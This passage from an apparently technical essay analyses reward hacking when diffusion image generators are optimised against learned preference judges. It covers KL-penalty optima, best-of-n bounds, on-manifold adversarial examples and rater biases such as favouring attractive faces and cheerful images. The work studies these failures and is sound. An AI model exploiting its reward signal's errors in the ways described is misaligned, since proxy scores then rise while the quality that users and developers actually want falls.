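where ∇ stands for the gradient. It comes to rest where the two terms cancel. The best natural image is such a place only if the tangential part of the error happens to be zero there.

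The judge that returned a + 100b in the previous section was an easy case because its entire error, 100b, lay in the normal direction, so projection would have removed it. But if people had preferred middling values of a, the judge would also have been wrong to score images higher as a increased, and projection would not have corrected that.

An error that is constant along the manifold does no harm, because its tangential part is zero everywhere. Preference training uses only score differences, so it can't detect such a constant. An error that rises and falls with the true value, as when a judge doubles every true value, preserves the ranking of natural images and only makes the optimiser push harder. Any other error puts at least one pair of natural images in the wrong order or falsely ties them. For example, HPSv3, a real judge, scored a clean picture far above the murky one that the prompt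 had asked for.

A developer is more likely to find the tangential part of the error than the normal part, because each choice between natural images gives evidence about the tangential part only. This makes the second view more hopeful, since more and better comparisons should shrink the error. However, an optimiser moves towards the images where the error is largest, and those may be rare in any dataset.

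### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let s be the colour saturation of a picture, with 1 as the ideal, and let n be the amount of faint off-manifold noise, which is zero in every natural image. Suppose that

true value = −(s − 1)²

proxy score = −(s − 1)² + 2s + 10n

The judge penalises extreme saturation, as people do, but it also adds 2s to the score for colour and 10n for noise. At the ideal picture (s = 1, n = 0), the gradient of the proxy is 2 in s and 10 in n. An unconstrained optimiser starting there therefore adds noise five times as fast as colour at first, and it keeps adding noise without limit because 10n has no maximum.

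If n is held at zero, the noise disappears, and with it most of the gradient. The remaining gradient, −2(s − 1) + 2, is zero at s = 2, so the optimiser moves from the ideal picture to one with twice the saturation. The proxy rises from 2 to 3, while the true value falls from 0 to −1. If pictures with s = 2 exist in nature, such as photographs of sunsets, no test of realism will detect the change.

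This search continues to the maximum, but developers usually add a KL penalty to stop it earlier. The next step is to work out where the penalty would stop it.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The objective from the first section was the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference generator. It has an exact solution:

p*(x) = ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Here ref(x) is the probability of the image under the reference generator and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives R(x) = β · log(p*(x)/ref(x)) + β · log Z. Putting this into the objective for any candidate distribution p yields

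average of R under p − β · KL(p ‖ ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The solution exists as long as Z is finite, a condition that *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) states explicitly. Z is always finite if the judge has a highest possible score.

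This is the optimum that, as Han and colleagues stress, never leaves the reference generator's range. Staying in range gives little protection, however, because the exponential splits into two factors:

exp(R/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(E/β)

The optimum favours overrated images exactly as strongly as it favours good ones.

One can sample from the optimum, p*, without changing the generator's weights. To do this, one draws images from the reference generator and keeps each with probability exp((R − R_max)/β), where R_max is the highest possible score. The kept images follow p*, and all of them are ordinary outputs of the original model.

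Suppose that in the example the reference generator always produces n = 0, and s follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.25. Tilting a normal distribution by a quadratic score gives another normal distribution, here with mean 1 + 1/(2β + 1) and variance β/(4β + 2). The expected true value is the negative of the sum of this variance and the squared distance between this mean and 1.

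| β | Average saturation | Expected proxy score | Expected true value | Draws needed per kept image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 1.00 | 1.75 | −0.250 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 2.05 | −0.235 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.39 | −0.278 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.63 | −0.375 | 3.8 |
| Approaching 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.000 | No limit |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. The true value improves a little as β falls to 3.5, because the judge does penalise extreme saturation, and then gets worse. Below β = 1.5, the tilted generator is worse than the original. At β = 0.5, the expected loss is 50% larger than before any optimisation, and reaching that point took fewer than four draws per image. Every sample in the table has n = 0, so checking only for noise would reveal nothing wrong, and a developer who looked only at the proxy score would keep lowering β.

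### Without a penalty, the highest score takes everything

As β approaches zero, the example's distribution shrinks to a single point. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that this collapse is always optimal when reward is maximised without a penalty. Suppose a generator could represent any distribution of images. If it gave some probability to an image below the highest score, moving that probability to the highest-scoring image would raise the average score. So an optimal generator produces only the highest-scoring image, or a mixture of such images if several tie.

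The formal version uses a Lagrange multiplier κ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Raising the probability of image x changes the objective at the rate R(x) − κ. Wherever this rate is negative, the optimal probability is zero. If it were positive anywhere, the optimiser could still improve the objective by adding probability there, so κ must equal the highest score, and only images with that score keep any probability. Jena and colleagues point out that reward dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the judge during training, can't avoid this result. It replaces the judge with an average of many partial judges, and that average is a score with its own maximum.

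They call the theorem the inevitability of reward hacking and conclude that hacking comes from the objective itself, not from deficient judges. That conclusion depends on their definition of reward hacking, which is mainly about lost variety. With a perfect judge, the collapsed generator would return the best possible picture every time. Its output would be monotonous, but this would not be reward hacking in the sense used here, because the proxy score and the true value would have risen together. With an imperfect judge, the result depends on whether the highest-scoring image deserves its score. The judge is likely to be inaccurate on that image, because among many good images with similar true values, the highest score will usually include a large positive error.

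The theorem also holds when all the candidates are natural images. The generator then produces the highest-scoring natural image every time. The proof assumes an idealised generator, and a real one with limited parameters and training won't reach that point. Jena and colleagues still saw severe loss of variety when they trained only a small set of added weights.

### Best-of-n selection stays inside the generator's range too

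Best-of-n selection tests the second view more cleanly than any gradient method because it only picks an image and doesn't change it. If people don't like its picks much better than ordinary samples, manifold drift can't be the reason.

Its effect on the distribution has a simple limit. Rank all the images the generator might make for a prompt by their score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary draw is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

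average of log(n · u^(n−1)) = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because the average of log u, for the best of n, is −1/n. Logarithms here are natural. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the result is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers quote it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. Their proof covers a finite number of outputs, and they credit *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) with extending the bound to continuous outputs, including those of diffusion models.

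The bound is 2.93 for n = 50 and 0.64 for n = 4. The tilt at β = 0.5 in the worked example has a divergence of about 0.60. So if the judge is bad enough, a shift within the bound for the best of four can leave users worse off.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n samples can beat an ordinary sample on the judge's own score at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 50 this is 98%, and the actual win rate will be close to that if ties are rare. In the animal test from the first section, the win rate according to GPT-4o was only 55.55%, so most of the clear wins by Aesthetic Score were not clear wins by GPT-4o's judgment. The test was small and rough, but this gap can't be due to images that the generator would never have produced.

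### The same distinction in image classifiers

Researchers studying adversarial attacks encountered this problem years before anyone trained an image generator on human preferences. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked whether the altered images that fool a classifier lie on the manifold or off it. To answer exactly, they built a dataset of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. The manifold was therefore the set of all images this procedure can produce.

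They first ran a standard attack that changes pixels directly. When they projected the attacked images back onto the manifold, they almost always recovered the original image. The attack had therefore moved the images off the manifold almost at right angles, as the first view predicts.

Then they attacked along the manifold. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, where nobody knows the true manifold, they approximated it with autoencoders. The attack looks for a small change ζ to an image's compressed code z that makes the classifier f wrong about the decoded picture:

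maximise over ζ: error of f on decoder(z + ζ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

Such a picture counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its true label is still the most probable one. Without this condition, the attack could turn a 5 into a 6 and count the classifier's correct answer as an error. Stutz and colleagues found examples that meet the condition, though these were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes looked meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

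Noise optimisation in image generation has the same structure, with the generator in place of the decoder, the starting noise in place of the code, and the judge in place of the classifier. A striking picture with no fly in it is close to an on-manifold adversarial example for the Aesthetic Score. The requirement that the label stay the same becomes a requirement that the picture's true value be no higher, which is harder to check because a picture's value, unlike a letter's label, is a matter of opinion.

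Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, while the success of the ordinary attack barely changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new images from the same source. Images off the manifold are a separate problem that more data of the same kind doesn't solve.

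If this carries over to judges, a judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons is useful evidence about on-manifold exploits but poor evidence about off-manifold ones. I expect it to carry over only partly, because the classifiers were small and the relation was weaker for clothing than for letters. For faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold examples didn't look realistic because the decoder was too crude.

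### Learned rewards on and off the support

In a closer antecedent, *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023), Yuan, Huang and colleagues start with many unlabelled images and a smaller set with noisy reward labels. They fit a judge to the labelled images, use it to label the rest, and train a diffusion model to generate images for any requested reward a. For the theory, they assume that all real data lie on a flat d-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space. The true reward then has one part that depends on position within the subspace and another that lowers the reward for images outside it.

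Their main theorem bounds the shortfall, which is the requested reward a minus the average true reward of the generated samples:

shortfall ≤ reward-learning error + on-support error + off-support error

The support is the set of possible data, which here is the subspace. The off-support error comes from samples outside the subspace. The on-support error comes from the generator producing the wrong mixture of samples within it. The reward-learning error comes from the judge, and it shrinks with more labels but grows as the requested images move further from the labelled ones.

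Perfect projection would eliminate only the off-support error. Of the two remaining errors, the reward-learning error is more relevant to the second view, although the name "on-support error" sounds like a better match. The reward-learning error depends on d and not on D, so it concerns differences among real data. It can grow as the target reward rises, even if every sample stays in the subspace, because few labelled images have rewards that high.

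The experiments are less conclusive than the theorem. In a simulation with d = 16 and D = 64, the true reward first rose with the requested reward and then fell. But the samples were drifting off the subspace while also moving away from the data within it, so either could have caused the fall.

Yuan and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a judge whose true target they knew exactly. They replaced the last layer of an image classifier with random numbers and treated its output as the true reward, which happened to favour colourful natural scenes over dull ones. They then trained a second network to imitate this reward from noisy labels on small photographs, and used that network as the judge for guidance. As they requested higher rewards, the judge's error, measured as the gap between predicted and true reward, grew. The pictures also became more colourful, and their quality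 visibly declined. The added colour was not itself an error, since the true reward favoured it, but the decline in quality suggests that at least part of the widening gap came from images leaving the manifold.

### Exploits that look natural

Some exploits are much harder to explain by images leaving the manifold. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports two from long training runs. The generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts had not mentioned any, because the judge tended to score pictures with people higher. It also drifted towards an anime or illustrated style whenever the prompt left the style open. A photograph of a street with a person in it is as natural as one without, so projection would not remove the person. Early in training, the judge's score rose together with the score from a held-out judge, PickScore. Later the PickScore score levelled off or fell. The worked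 example shows the same pattern, where mild optimisation helps and strong optimisation hurts.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes something similar for judges of human preference, where images collapse into recurring styles, colours and visual templates. Both accounts are based largely on looking at samples, and neither establishes how common the exploits are.

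Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP score alone. After 200 steps, CLIP score had risen by 3.40%, while the scores from two judges of human preference had hardly changed. After 400 steps, CLIP score had risen by 7.27%, and the other two scores had fallen by 2.78% and 4.38%. These results fit the second view well, but Ba and colleagues describe the images this kind of training produces as pixelated and lacking detail, which seems closer to the first view.

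Their formal definition of reward hacking excludes on-manifold exploits. For each prompt, they take the set of perceptually admissible images. A picture counts as hacked only if its score on some judge exceeds the highest in that set and its perceived quality is below the lowest in the set. An admissible image cannot score above the set's maximum, so it can never count as hacked. In the worked example, the picture with s = 2 would not count as hacked if viewers found it admissible, although it has the worst true value in the table. The definition suits their purpose of explaining visible collapse, but a developer who adopts it will not be looking for exploits such as an unrequested person in the street.

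### Limiting probability instead of possibility

The best reply to the second view is that a KL penalty is a stronger constraint than confining images to the generator's range. Confinement only limits which images are possible, while a KL penalty also limits how much more common any kind of image is likely to become. A tight penalty limits the damage. In the worked example, β = 3 leaves the user better off despite the judge's large error.

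Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) state this reply as a theorem in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, here the reference generator. They prove that optimising the proxy minus a suitable penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They recommend the chi-squared divergence, χ², as the penalty. This is the average of (p(x)/ref(x) − 1)² over the reference generator's images, and it penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL does.

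For single images, one can derive a bound of this type in a few steps. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true value under the reference generator, and let σ(R) and σ(V) be their standard deviations. Split the score into a part proportional to the true value and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Moving from ref to p can't raise the average of the remainder by more than √χ² of its own standard deviations. It follows that

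gain in V / σ(V) ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in R / σ(R) − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

In the worked example, ρ is exactly one third, which indicates a poor judge. At β = 3, the bound still guarantees that true value rises by at least 0.009, and it actually rises by 0.015. At β = 1, the bound is negative, so it guarantees no gain, and true value falls. Staying on the manifold gives no comparable guarantee, because a generator can stay there while making its most overrated image a million times as common.

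*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives a related result for best-of-n selection. Guarantees about the proxy also hold for the true reward if they are loosened by the judge's largest error multiplied by the total variation distance between the new distribution and the old. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If the distribution hardly changes, the guarantees loosen only slightly, even when the judge's largest error is large.

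Results from real generators suggest the same. *DeRaDiff* (2026) compares versions of Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to v1.5, trained with different penalty strengths (β). It classes the version with β = 250 as severely hacked, 500 as moderately hacked, 750 as mildly hacked and 2,000 as healthy. These values are on a different scale from those in the worked example. The paper measures hacking by the FID between each version's pictures and those of the healthy one. This distance shows how much the pictures differ, but it can't by itself show that they are worse.

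The penalty that provides the guarantee limits real improvements as well as false ones. Suppose the judge in the example were perfect, with no bonus for colour or noise. At β = 3.5, the expected true value would rise only from −0.250 to −0.219, though the best possible value is 0. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the perfect judge's result to −0.042 but reduce the faulty judge's result to −0.736. With the faulty judge, the best choice of β achieves one sixteenth of the possible improvement. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* likewise notes that the penalty slows the growth of the reward by pulling the generator back towards its pretrained state. This is a drawback where that state is poor, and Han and colleagues accept that a weak generator may benefit from moving beyond its original range.

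The penalty must also stay tied to the original generator. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that tilts accumulate if the developer keeps replacing the reference with the latest tuned model. Each round adds another factor of exp(R/β), so two rounds at β = 3 amount to one round at β = 1.5. In the example, the second round cancels the entire gain from the first, and a third leaves the user worse off than at the start. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses two penalties, one tied to the pretrained model and the other to the most recent version. If the score stayed fixed, the first penalty would stop the total tilt from growing without limit. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) points out that real training methods often control the KL divergence only indirectly,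 because they penalise changes in the sampling path even when the distribution of finished images is unchanged.

Choosing β well would require knowing the true value, and whose true value to use, because the proxy score keeps rising past the best setting. With n = 0, the proxy in the worked example equals −(s − 2)² + 3. For a user whose ideal saturation is 2, the judge's error is therefore a constant, so the judge ranks these images correctly.

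## Third view: the judge reproduces the taste of its raters

The third view holds that a judge is working correctly when it gives a clean, cheerful picture a high score, because raters chose pictures like it and training fitted the score to their choices. Guo and colleagues, who defend this view, accept that any population has a mean or most common preference, but they object to applying it to everyone. They write that such a judge serves "an imaginary, abstract person", and they find the judge more troublesome the better it predicts that person's choices.

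They accept that a generator may follow general taste when the user hasn't expressed a preference, and ask only that it carry out explicit requests for something else. They mean pictures that depart from convention on purpose, for example through clashing colours, odd scale or negative emotions, and not a generator's accidental mistakes.

The previous section wrote the judge's score as R(x) = V(x) + E(x), the true value plus an error. Let M(x) be the score that a perfect model of the raters would give, with all raters pooled and under the instructions they received. The error then splits in two:

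E(x) = [R(x) − M(x)] + [M(x) − V(x)]

R − M is the prediction error, the judge's failure to predict its raters' choices, and more comparisons should shrink it. M − V is the target error, the gap between what raters choose and what the designer or user wanted. More comparisons from the same raters under the same instructions don't change the target error, because they only measure M more precisely. Guo and colleagues are mainly concerned with the target error.

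### What a single score does to different tastes

Suppose users differ only in how much colour saturation they like, and a picture's value to each user falls by the squared distance from that user's ideal. If everyone gets the same picture, the best choice is the average of the ideals, and the average loss equals their variance. If two equal groups have ideals of 1 and 3, the compromise at 2 gives every user a loss of one point, which a separate picture for each group would avoid. A better judge can't reduce this loss, because the example already assumes a perfect one.

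When raters choose between distinct styles, a modest majority can turn into nearly uniform output. Suppose 60% of raters prefer photographs and 40% prefer drawings, whatever the subject. A perfect Bradley–Terry judge scores photographs higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Without a penalty, an optimiser will make only photographs. If a KL penalty is added and the reference generator makes both styles equally often, photographs take 60% of the output at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1.

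Screening the raters can strengthen the majority further. If the developer dropped half of the people who prefer drawings, perhaps because their answers looked unreliable, the remaining raters would split 75 to 25. The lead would grow to 1.10 points, and photographs would make up 75% of the output at β = 1. Guo and colleagues make a related complaint about HPSv3, reporting that its developers imposed real-world and expert-rating constraints that limit creative deviation and variety of style. HPSv3 also estimates how widely people's preferences vary, but it models a general preference rather than individual ones.

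### Requests for pictures that raters would mark down

To test judges on unconventional requests, Guo and colleagues took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They also took 12 dimensions of quality, such as lighting, colour and detail, from VisionReward, a judge that scores each dimension separately. VisionReward's guidelines for raters describe what counts as bad on each dimension. A vision-language model rewrote each caption as a prompt for an image with some of these bad qualities. One prompt describes a dimly lit street with a barely visible red double-decker bus, meant to evoke loneliness and anxiety.

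As with the clean and noisy pictures in the first section, each judge scored a pair of pictures, here one made from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The judge was correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, labelled the better fit in each pair, and Guo and colleagues dropped the ties. Its labels agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The AUROC in the table also reflects the margin between each judge's two scores, and 0.5 is chance.

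| Scorer | Learned from human preferences? | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L | No | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS (first version) | Yes | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | Yes | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.381 | 0.385 |

All six preference judges did worse than the two scorers trained only to match images with text. Several of the six were built from CLIP or BLIP, so trouble interpreting the prompts probably doesn't explain the result. Each new version of HPS is also less accurate than the last, as we would expect if closer agreement with average taste makes a judge worse at unusual requests. But this is weak evidence for a trend, because the versions differ in their data and HPSv3 also has a different architecture.

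PickScore complicates a general claim about preference training. It is almost as accurate as GPT-5-Chat (0.853), which Guo and colleagues included as an outside check. One possible reason is that PickScore's raters wrote their own prompts. Someone who asked for a murky street knows they wanted one, while a hired rater may find the request strange and choose the prettier picture. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the target error depends partly on who does the rating.

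CLIP-L's accuracy and its F1 score of 0.954 together imply that the picture from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in roughly nine or more pairs out of ten. A scorer that simply favored ugly pictures would therefore have done very well, so a high score doesn't prove that a judge can tell which picture fits the request. The test can still show that HPSv3's taste often outweighs the request. Because a model wrote the prompts to create a conflict, the results don't measure how often users run into one.

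Guo and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on emotion. Google's image model Nano Banana generated happy faces and then edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, with everything else meant to stay the same. The judges scored both versions against a prompt that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 gave the matching face the higher score in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The corresponding figures were 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

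Guo and colleagues call this tendency toxic positivity. However, the happy face was always the unedited one. If editing left slight blemishes, a judge sensitive to image quality might mark down the edited face for that reason, while BLIP might not. Editing sad faces into happy ones would help separate the two explanations.

### Real photographs and paintings

All these pictures came from generators, so a defender of the first view could say that they may have left the range of natural images. Guo and colleagues therefore turned to AVA, a dataset of photographs from professional photography platforms. Its labels include traits such as motion blur and image grain, which they treat as deliberate choices by the photographer. A search directed by a language model found about 6,270 candidates. A second model checked each photograph and wrote two captions, one that included the unusual style and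 one that described only the content. After the check, 2,928 photographs remained.

The generator Z-Image Turbo then made a clean picture from each content-only caption. HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that included the style. The photograph should score higher, since the generator's caption left out the style, but the clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that usually runs from about 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points each for intentional blur and extreme exposure, and 13.2 for analog degradation.

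A realism constraint that works as intended could not reject these photographs, because they came from a camera and are natural images by definition. Projection onto the manifold would keep both the photograph and the clean picture, and HPSv3 would still rank the clean one first.

In practice, a realism constraint relies on some stand-in for the manifold, and the stand-in may carry a taste of its own. A denoiser may remove film grain, and a penalty for visible artifacts may count blur as a defect. Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, make a similar complaint about the models that developers use to filter training images. Such a model may class a blurry image as low quality even when the photographer wanted the blur. (Krea is a company that trains image generators.)

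The first view remains possible. Guo and colleagues note that HPSv3's training data included real images, so photographs in general aren't new to it. But the developers used those images as an upper bound on quality, and deliberately degraded photographs may have been rare among them. If so, HPSv3 could be unreliable on degraded photographs because they differ from its training images, even though they are natural. The remedy would be broader training data, since keeping the generator close to natural images wouldn't help.

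It is also unclear whether HPSv3's mistake on these photographs is target error or prediction error. Finding out would require showing people the photograph, the clean picture and the prompt, with the instructions that HPSv3's raters received. If they chose the clean picture, HPSv3 would be reproducing their taste; if they chose the photograph, it would be failing to predict its own raters, as on the second view. The human check in the 300-prompt test doesn't settle this, because its participants judged which picture fitted the prompt better. HPSv3's raters were supposed to consider fit as well as appeal, so many of them might well have chosen the photograph. Guo and colleagues' claim that the judge works as intended is therefore less secure than their claim that it overrides requests.

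They also scored about 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset, using captions written by a vision-language model. The average HPSv3 score was 5.86, which would rank tenth of twelve on the August 2025 HPSv3 leaderboard, below most modern image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. BLIP matched the paintings with their captions almost perfectly (0.996, against 0.086 when the captions were shuffled), so BLIP could recognise their subjects.

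The paintings are weaker evidence than the photographs because the leaderboard uses different prompts and nobody had asked for these paintings in preference to something else. A low score for *The Scream* is a mistake only if HPSv3 is supposed to measure artistic merit or a user has asked for a picture like it.

### Generators trained on average taste

Guo and colleagues found similar behaviour in some generators trained with such judges. DanceFlux is a version of the open generator FLUX.1 Dev trained further on HPSv2.1 and CLIP score. About 64% of its pictures from the 300 rewritten prompts showed the requested effects no better than its pictures from the ordinary captions did. Including CLIP score in the training didn't prevent this, although CLIP-L usually identifies the right picture from a pair.

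The drop in HPSv3 score shows how far each generator moved from its usual polish when the prompt asked for unattractive effects. When the images were scored against the ordinary caption, the score fell by 9.4 points for Nano Banana, 3.2 for FLUX.1 Dev and 1.1 for DanceFlux.

The results for other generators are more mixed. Guo and colleagues found that Playground v2.5, which its developers tuned heavily for aesthetics, succeeded significantly less often than Stable Diffusion XL. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore did not succeed significantly less often than its base model (p = 0.57), even though its pictures stayed more conventionally attractive. The test counts any small advantage as a success, so a generator can pass while only partly complying.

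The contrast is easier to see with emotions. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts, inserted one of four emotions into each, and used BLIP to score how well the resulting face showed it. DanceFlux had become better at happiness but worse at the other three emotions. It averaged 0.61 for happy faces, 0.27 for angry, 0.33 for fearful and 0.36 for sad ones, while FLUX.1 Dev scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research by Mehta and Buntain found that generators leaned towards negative emotions, so cheerfulness can't be a general property of image generators.

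### Attractive faces and image quality

Mannering and colleagues measured the taste of raters directly. They recruited 51 people and kept 47 after exclusions. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality", and others by aesthetic preference. They then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The participants believed that AI had generated all the faces, but half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits.

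The main analysis compares only the real photographs within each set, so differences between real and generated images can't affect it. Participants tended to rank photographs of more attractive people higher, whether they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Faces that looked trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity had no significant effect.

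This is good evidence of target error. A developer who asks raters about fidelity gets answers that partly reflect attractiveness, and a judge that predicted those answers perfectly would reproduce the same bias. The main weakness, as Mannering and colleagues say, is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so placing a face first may have led them to rate it as more attractive.

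To estimate how much attractiveness could affect a public leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues simulated Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. They matched the less attractive real faces (average rating 34.1) against the more attractive generated ones (67.9), using the participants' actual choices. Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces led by an average of 124 points, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 67% of comparisons.

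They then matched the more attractive real faces (63.5) against the less attractive generated ones (53.7). The real faces led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. Mannering and colleagues say the simulations demonstrate a vulnerability and don't estimate how distorted existing leaderboards are. That seems right, since they selected the faces to create the contrast.

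### The same bias in the judges

If raters favour attractive faces, a judge trained on their choices should learn to favour them too. Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits and used an editing program to strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time. They made four edits per portrait for each of 40 attributes, which produced 16,000 images. They scored every image with the neutral caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with the strength of the edit.

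| Judge | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

For MPS, a pointy nose had the same correlation to two decimal places. Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for either of the two controls, CLIP and LAION Aesthetics. CLIP is the more informative control because several of the judges started from it, so the pattern seems to have appeared during preference training. LAION Aesthetics learned from human ratings of images, though not from choices between them, so training on human judgments doesn't always produce this bias.

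More detailed captions usually weakened the correlation but removed it only for ImageReward. Its raters' instructions put the least weight on personal taste. The raters also described and scored each image before ranking them, which may have drawn their attention to quality.

The editing program may have changed more than attractiveness, including image quality. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with unedited photographs. They used only HPSv3, because the other preference judges had been trained only on generated images. HPSv3's score had a correlation of 0.35 with human labels for attractiveness in each of two datasets. Attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in score, which is much less than the edited faces suggest but far from negligible. In a regression on all 40 attributes of the CelebA-HQ photographs, attractiveness was the strongest predictor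 by a wide margin.

An optimiser can turn a moderate correlation into a large change in the images. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, the noise-optimisation method from the first section, to raise the HPSv2.1 score of images generated from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a separate model trained on human labels. Before optimisation, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt, with an average attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps, the average had risen to 0.87 and the HPSv2.1 score from 0.284 to 0.348. With SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

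HPSv2.1 was given the word "unattractive", but raising its score produced attractive images. Fine-tuning two generators on preference judges also made the faces they generated more attractive, younger and more often female. By August 2026, at least 10 of the 18 open-weight generators on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, had undergone some form of preference training.

### Taking attractiveness out of the score

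Mannering and colleagues tried to correct the scores after the fact. They hold that attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt asks for it. For prompts that don't mention it, they replace the judge's score S with

Ŝ = S + b · A + c

where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They choose the numbers b and c to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

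They fitted the correction separately for each pair of judge and generator, using 1,000 images, and tested it on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four judges and five generators, the original correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 and the corrected ones from −0.01 to 0.11.

The correction works well for scoring finished pictures, but the published tests don't show what would happen if someone optimised against the corrected score. The predictor agrees with human labels only 81% of the time, so an optimiser could search for faces that people find attractive but the predictor doesn't label as attractive. Mannering and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that inherits the predictor's biases. They consider the effect of the instructions the more lasting result. Asking raters about fidelity reduced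 the bias in the ratings themselves but didn't eliminate it.

### The "AI look"

A generator can also pick up the taste of the aesthetic scorers used to choose its training images. Drew Breunig's blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes a familiar "AI look" with shiny surfaces, bright light, waxy skin and too much background blur. He quotes the Krea team, which had just released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator designed to avoid this look. The team thinks developers have concentrated on measurable abilities, such as rendering text or drawing the right number of fingers, and neglected style. It adds that developers tend to choose training images with the same few aesthetic scorers. It found one of these, LAION Aesthetics, highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

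An independent audit, *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), supports part of this. It examined how the same scorer had filtered about 1.2 billion images, and found that the scorer disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and removed those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. This kind of bias enters before anyone optimises against a judge, so a KL penalty won't remove it.

The Krea team also blames the merging of tastes. It accepts that large and varied data help with anatomy, text and prompt-following, where there is a correct answer, but it considers mixing almost adversarial for aesthetics. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a generator trained on both sets of choices suits neither, much like the compromise at 2 in the saturation example above. Weights & Biases' summary of the release, *Krea releases the open weights for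 FLUX.1 Krea*, adds that public preference datasets often introduced symmetry, soft textures and bland composition.

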